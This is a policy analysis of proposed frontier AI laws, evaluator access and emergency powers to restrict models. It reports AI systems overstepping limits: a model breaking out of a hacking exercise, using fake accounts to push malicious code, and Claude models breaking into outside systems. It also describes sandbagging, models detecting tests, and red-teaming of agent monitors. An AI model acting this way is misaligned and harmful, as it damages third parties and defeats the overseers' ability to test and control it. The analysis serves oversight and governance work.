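Many duties in frontier AI law begin when a developer releases a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a developer to report publicly on each new model by the day of deployment, which it defines as making the model available to outsiders. By then, the developer's own staff have usually begun to use the model, and someone may already have stolen its weights.

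### Why release is a late starting point

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 million bits a second, copying it would take about nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief gets it without the filters and monitoring that surround the public product.

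A model can also act in ways its developer did not intend while it is still being built and tested. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A law that covered models only from release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the model.

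Some models never reach the public. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same disclosure revealed a safety gap that a regulator who examined only the public product would have missed. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors and not by Anthropic, had access.

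Safety testing can itself cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code.

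In four other cases, Claude models broke into outside systems because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of them. Staff came across the records containing the fourth while assembling material for the non-profit evaluator METR. That break-in happened in January, and they found it in August.

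Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outsiders need access throughout development. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, might run copies of itself inside the company or sabotage its successor. Safety also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Apollo tests models for deception and was seeking this kind of access for itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the incidents of 2026 support it.

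Developers train many experimental models, most of them harmless, and fully assessing each one would waste the time of scarce experts. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers instead choose trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which they run lighter tests. They do a full assessment only when there is reason to.

### What a safety framework must contain

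The main legal tool for this early period is the safety framework, which large developers would have to adopt under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements. Companies that sign the European code agree to do much the same.

| Element | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | State the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Define levels of risk by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached |
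| Assessment | Compare each model with the thresholds and bring in a third party | Assess risk throughout the model's life |
| Mitigation | Have a third party assess whether precautions work | Choose precautions that withstand attempts to defeat them |
| Security of weights | Protect unpublished weights from unauthorised change or transfer | Protect weights from outsiders, insiders and the model itself |
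| Internal use | Review the results before deciding whether staff may use the model | Continue development or use only if the risk is acceptable |
| Governance | Set up internal practices to make sure the company follows the framework | Assign responsibility for risk at each level of the company |

For hacking, the developer might set the threshold at a model breaking into a simulated company network without help. Staff would test each major version during training. If a version crossed the threshold, the framework would require tighter security for the weights and a filter on requests for attack code. A senior manager would then have to decide whether employees could use the model, and whether it could access the internet or change the developer's own software.

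The FRONTIER text does not specify which thieves the security has to stop, though the cost depends heavily on this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A developer could meet so vague a duty with one of the lower levels. The European code requires companies to name the attackers they plan for, including outside criminals and disloyal staff. The need for some security duty is widely accepted, and of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal to legislators did not include one.

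A more serious weakness is that the developer usually writes the thresholds and then judges whether its own model has crossed them. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the confidential version of the same report and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

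Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if crossing a threshold brings expensive duties, developers have a reason to report a figure just below it. Legislators could remove much of that temptation by requiring developers to publish the full range of their estimates and take precautions once the upper end crosses the threshold.

A developer can also change its own thresholds. The FRONTIER text lets a company change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, so a company could raise a limit just before a new model reached it. Some changes are sensible, because tests improve and some old thresholds measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A rule could allow such changes but keep the old threshold for any model already in training,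 so that a company couldn't avoid its own limit by raising it.

The bill would also make large developers send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which is slow for this industry. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September could have begun and ended between two summaries. The separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours might have covered it, but only if OpenAI had classed the episode as one.

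### Employees who see a problem

Regulators may not learn about a company's internal use of a model unless someone inside the company tells them. CSIS found that most of the frameworks it compared protect whistleblowers, but that New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for them.

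That leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. Suppose a programmer on a product team discovers that an agent has switched off its own activity log. Her job is not risk management, so the special protection in SB 53 may not cover her. California's general law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may not break any law. SB 53's protection for employees also does not clearly cover contractors, such as those who used Anthropic's models without the biological filters.

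Companies can also discourage criticism with money. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped those terms only after the news site Vox reported them. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it would not stop an employer from dismissing someone who does. A law can address developers' fair concern about trade secrets by protecting reports to the regulator, whether or not it also protects disclosures to the press.

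### Who should do the testing?

Developers know most about their models and can test them first. But they lose money if they find a reason to delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly they tested. State legislators have nevertheless hesitated to require outside checks. Illinois made outside audits compulsory, but California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and later removed it, CSIS reports, so SB 53 only requires developers to say whether they used one. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

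Outside reviewers can carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what its framework promised, or an assessment of adequacy, which checks whether its precautions are good enough. A company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would require the audit for large developers and both reviews for very large ones. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, compares the assessment to a crash test in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

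Under the July text, the developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

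The SAFE AI Act proposes putting government evaluators inside the company, where they would have no client to please and could draw on secret intelligence about what foreign hackers want. But these evaluators would be hard to recruit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, has voluntary agreements with five leading developers, but it competes for staff with companies that pay far more. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The bill's July text gives the Under Secretary's new office neither that funding nor that pay authority.

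Governments can also misuse or mishandle a test. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models in June, Hadfield recounts, Anthropic disputed the danger and objected that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. If officials test and restrict a model in private, nobody else can check the test or the decision to restrict. Private verifiers could provide a second opinion, while government evaluators would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient verifier. A law could use both, at least for the few developers with the most dangerous models.

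### How outside evaluation worked in 2026

Developers had already begun to give outside evaluators access before the law required it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally. Later work was more detailed but covered one company at a time.

In September, METR (2026) summarised its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluators ran a few tests of their own but relied mainly on what Anthropic gave them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. They judged the risk from Anthropic's models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Confidential examples led them to think that Anthropic's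 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It is the most informative outside study of a developer so far, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop AI faster.

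OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

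| Evaluation | Time and staff | Evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of access to the model | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | A fairly light review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
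| METR on research speed | Eleven weeks; equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own tests of its models' conduct | Can redact confidential information |

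Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports this along with METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access, a risk for any evaluator who works by invitation.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. A law would help most here. Under the FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could obtain a verifier's unredacted report, and the Under Secretary could review any redaction that seemed too broad. Anthropic could still keep its methods from competitors, but it would no longer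 make the final decision about what counted as a secret. The right to all "reasonably necessary" information would also make it harder to cancel a check halfway through.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but made the same criticism. Six weeks is enough time to review a set of tests, but not to watch a model develop from the start of training to release.

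Gyges (2026), the harshest critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors placed in banks. Gyges replies that METR has only about 35 employees, that by its own account some have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The comparison does fail on authority, since METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement a fig leaf, because METR has published findings that embarrassed the company.

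### What a test result can establish

A test can prove that a danger exists much more easily than it can prove that none does. One successful break-in shows that a model can break in. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs reveal nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

A model that misbehaves about once in every 3,300 runs could still get through 10,000 test runs without misbehaving. If agents based on it performed a million tasks a day, they would misbehave around 300 times. Even though Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of the British runs, a tester who stopped after ten would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

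The formula also assumes that the tester knows how to bring out what the model can do. A model may fail at hacking because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time, then succeed for a more patient criminal. It may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A positive result has limits too. The British institute had switched off the product's safeguards, so its runs showed what the model could do but did not measure how often a customer would meet such behaviour.

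The most awkward problem is that models can often detect when they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against people's wishes, which cut covert actions from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned being tested more often after the training, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

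XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the British incident, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because only better training would make the public safer.

Testers can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests more realistic, keeping them secret and studying what the model does in real internal work. They can also compare versions from different stages of training, since an early version may not yet have learned to recognise a test. These methods all need access that a developer does not give to the public. The need for that access is a stronger reason to put evaluators inside the company than the number of tests they could run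 there.

### Who pays the verifier?

The FRONTIER bill makes the developer hire its own verifier. It requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to report where their money comes from, but a verifier known for being strict may still get no clients.

The best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely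 to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Evaluating a frontier model is harder than measuring emissions from a chimney, and there may be too few qualified verifiers to assign them at random. The government could still choose the verifier and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also have a second team repeat part of the work, which the FRONTIER text already allows.

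Evaluators who take no cash from a developer can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models, which Gyges argues is worth a great deal of money. Job offers can also create conflicts. One member of METR's November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had an unconflicted colleague review that person's work. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would help, but it might make evaluators harder to recruit.

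Verifiers also need a reason to be careful. Under the July text, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for deliberate misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, no small organisation would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt it. This protection is too broad, however, because it also covers careless verifiers.

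### How much proof is enough?

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the evidence for it insufficient, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that the evidence in the report did not establish the conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion largely because of information that appeared after the model's release, including the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

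Opus 4.6 would have met a legal standard that required a model to be probably safe, but the original report would have failed one that required the developer to prove this before release. The choice between these standards determines who bears the risk when nobody knows whether a model is safe, and a law should state which one it uses.

The FRONTIER Act requires precautions "adequate to ensure" that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This wording suggests that doubt should count against the developer, but the Act does not specify how confident the verifier must be. The test may also permit large risks. Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, which is less than the expected benefit, so the model passes. If five developers each release such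 a model, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% a year, even though each model passes on its own.

Other dangerous industries use absolute limits on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, however cheap the electricity. Unlike a test that weighs risks against benefits, such a limit doesn't become more lenient as the product becomes more useful. But nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from data on thousands of pumps, whereas nobody can show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in 10,000. A legislator who copied that limit would in effect ban frontier models.

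Regulators should require more evidence for steps that are harder to undo. A developer that wants a few employees to use a model on isolated computers might only have to show that the isolation works. Connecting the model to the company's own code and training systems should require evidence about how it behaves and whether monitoring would catch harmful behavior. Publishing the weights should require the most evidence, because the developer could not recall them if a problem were discovered later.

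### If adequate tests do not yet exist

Some critics conclude that compulsory testing is premature. Hadfield supports the FRONTIER approach but accepts most of their premise. She writes that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". She argues that licensing would create a paying market for verifiers, which would attract the money and talent to develop better tests. This is plausible, but a market can also reward verifiers for cheap certificates, and the public may trust a certificate more than it deserves.

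The July text does not really resolve this. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable risk. An honest official might decide that no plan met that standard. Very large developers would then have no duty to hire a verifier, because that duty begins up to a year after the first licence. Or the official might lower the standard to get the system started, and a licence would then give little assurance that the risk was acceptable.

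Inspectors can make many useful checks without a science of AI safety. They can find out whether the biological filter runs on every platform, whether a test environment connects to the internet, how quickly someone could copy the weights, and whether the activity logs are complete. Several of the failures of 2026 involved ordinary problems like these. Inspectors can also test monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways round the system that watches its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

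The lack of good tests also makes rapid deployment harder to justify. If even the developer cannot tell whether a model is safe, that is a reason to begin with limited use under close watch. Legislators could set a fixed starting date for the basic inspections and introduce judgements of overall safety as the methods improve. Until then, verifiers should state which dangers they tested for and which they could not, instead of issuing a single pass or fail.

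## Permission to release a model and power to withdraw it

An inspector who finds a dangerous fault in a model can only report it unless the law gives someone the power to act. Legislators can require developers to get permission before releasing a model, or let an official order it off the market afterwards. People often call both arrangements licensing, although they put very different burdens on developers and governments.

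### What happens if the authority stays silent

If a developer wants to release a model on 1 June, a registration rule requires it to tell the authority who it is and what it has built, but it can go ahead without waiting for a reply. An advance-notice rule might require it to send test results by 1 May, which gives the authority a month to look for problems, but the developer may still release the model on 1 June unless somebody stops it. Under approval regulation, it must wait until the authority agrees, even if that takes until September.

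Under emergency suspension, the developer can release a model without permission, and the authority has to justify stopping it. Recall means getting a product back from the people who already have it. For a model that runs as an online service, suspension and recall have the same effect, because the developer can switch the service off. But once a model's weights are public, nobody can retrieve the copies.

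The main difference between advance notice and approval is whether a product can be released if the regulator doesn't respond. Under a 1938 American law, a new medicine could go on sale 60 days after the manufacturer applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, distrusted the evidence on a sedative called thalidomide and had to keep restarting the 60-day period by asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, and in 1962 Congress replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement that the FDA approve new medicines before they are sold.

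OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law resembles the 1938 rule. It would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

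### Where each proposal stands

| Proposal | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developer needs a licence from an independent body | Audits and enforcement by the same body |
| China's interim measures (2023) | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Authorities can order corrections or suspend the service |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer must be able to shut the model down; no approval | Developer decides when to shut down, unless a court orders it |
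| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Large developers register; no approval | Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block it | Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders |

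In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and the data it used, and report incidents to keep its licence. The licence would apply to the company rather than to each product, and the framework leaves open whether a licensed company would need new permission for its next model.

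A 2025 bill from the two senators would require government testing before a company could market an advanced model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate calls for a later plan recommending certification and licensing rules based on the test results. Testing first is sensible because officials would know more about what the tests can detect before they made a model's release depend on them.

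China's rules formally require a filing, but in practice they work much like approval. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must assess the service's security and file with the authorities, who review the filing before the service opens. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. China's internet regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

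That number shows that a government can review hundreds of services. It is weaker evidence that the review reduces catastrophic risk, because many of the questions check for content the Communist Party forbids, and a model that answers them acceptably can still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it uses internally.

SB 1047 would not have required approval to release a model. Before training a model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to build the ability to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. Companies that publish weights could therefore have complied, but the bill would not have protected against copies outside their control. Developers would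 also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital that relied on the model.

No state has enacted a shutdown duty of this kind for frontier models. The state laws that AEI describes centre on transparency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea in Congress in July with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, the bill would require the largest developers to be able to stop a system that malfunctions or escapes control, and to keep records for investigators. The Department of Homeland Security could also order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), whereas SB 1047 gave no official that power.

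Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, independent verifiers would do the testing. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

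Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few of the evaluations needed to decide whether to do so.

Support for letting the government block models extends beyond these bills. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators in September wanted this power and a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Anthropic's own draft bill also includes a narrow blocking power.

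### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act's July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American plan for stopping a model. A verifier might, for example, tell the Commerce Secretary that a newly released model can shut down hospital computers without human help and that attackers have started using it.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

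The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, but it does not have to shut down the whole model. For example, the Secretary could let hospitals and security companies keep using the model, or stop only the features that let it act on other computers. An order can also apply to development and internal use. It covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's answers, unless the order exempts them.

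| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

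At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal procurement rules for suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges the complaint.

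The time limits partly make up for this. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that decision comes before day 45, so a developer that applies on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31 would be free on day 38 unless a final order followed. Delay hurts the government's case, because if the Secretary fails to decide at all, the provisional order runs out and no final order can replace it. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

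A final order requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A developer that thinks it has solved the problem can apply for release from the order and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

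Only the federal district court in Washington can review a final order. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the risks differently. Except for certain constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the final order is issued. A mistaken provisional order could keep a product off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

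A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it might find the penalty cheaper than obeying. The criminal penalty is harder to treat as a business expense, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but the bill does not require this for provisional orders. Hospitals using the model in the example might therefore not learn from the government why it had stopped working. Legislators could fix this by requiring a short public notice that leaves out the technical details.

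Trahan's November revision keeps a blocking power, but the July text's time limits, burden of proof and penalties may still change before a final version. Some of the pressure is for a weaker power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets the FRONTIER Act's casualty or damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, because the government had already restricted two models without having to show such a risk.

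### Licensing without a statute in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them.

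Export controls can be used to take a product away from Americans, because they can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company has little chance of a quick hearing in court.

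The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then OpenAI had changed its plans. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

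OpenAI had formally agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes that the programme was voluntary in name only. The centre accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too, but it objects to the process. Congress had not authorised a licensing system, the government kept its framework secret after finishing it in August, and companies had no published standard for what their models had to achieve.

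Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The centre imagines officials giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders had reason to ask whether the export controls were entirely about safety.

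One can defend what the government did, because Mythos had frightening hacking abilities, no statute covered them, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. The FRONTIER procedure might have taken longer. But companies that have to guess what officials want, instead of building models to meet a known standard, have a reason to please officials in other ways. The centre therefore asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

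Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would have helped Anthropic if the Commerce Department had cited such a risk. A future administration could avoid it by giving a lesser reason, such as a foreign government's interest in the model.

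Meanwhile, informal control has grown. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. They say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Congress is therefore partly deciding whether licensing will have published rules.

### The argument for approval

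Supporters of approval need to explain why the developer should wait. The danger of AI is not a sufficient reason, since emergency orders, audits and lawsuits also respond to danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made a version of the argument for waiting. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread. It considered licensing as one response. The full argument has four premises.

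1. Some harms cannot be undone after release.
2. Tests can reveal the danger in time.
3. An authority can judge the results.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

The first premise is clearly true of published weights but only partly true of online services, as June showed when Anthropic's models disappeared and came back. But withdrawing a service does not undo what people did with it. A criminal who has used it to find a way into a power company's computers still knows the way in, and a competitor may already have trained a smaller model on its answers.

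Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argue in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) that alarm about new technologies tends to rise quickly and fade as people become familiar with them, so laws written at the height of the alarm are likely to be bad. For example, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, and no disaster followed.

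False alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence before imposing a waiting period, but they do little to justify ignoring evidence once it exists. Tests have already shown that Mythos can break into networks. The GPT-2 episode also shows that releasing a model in stages can be a cautious approach with few drawbacks.

An AEI report, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), raises the most fundamental objection to the second premise. Bronwyn Howell argues in it that governments have borrowed risk management from fields where experts can list the possible failures and estimate how likely they are. Nobody can do that for a generative model, because users keep finding new things to do with it, so an official who approves one certifies it without anyone knowing its risks.

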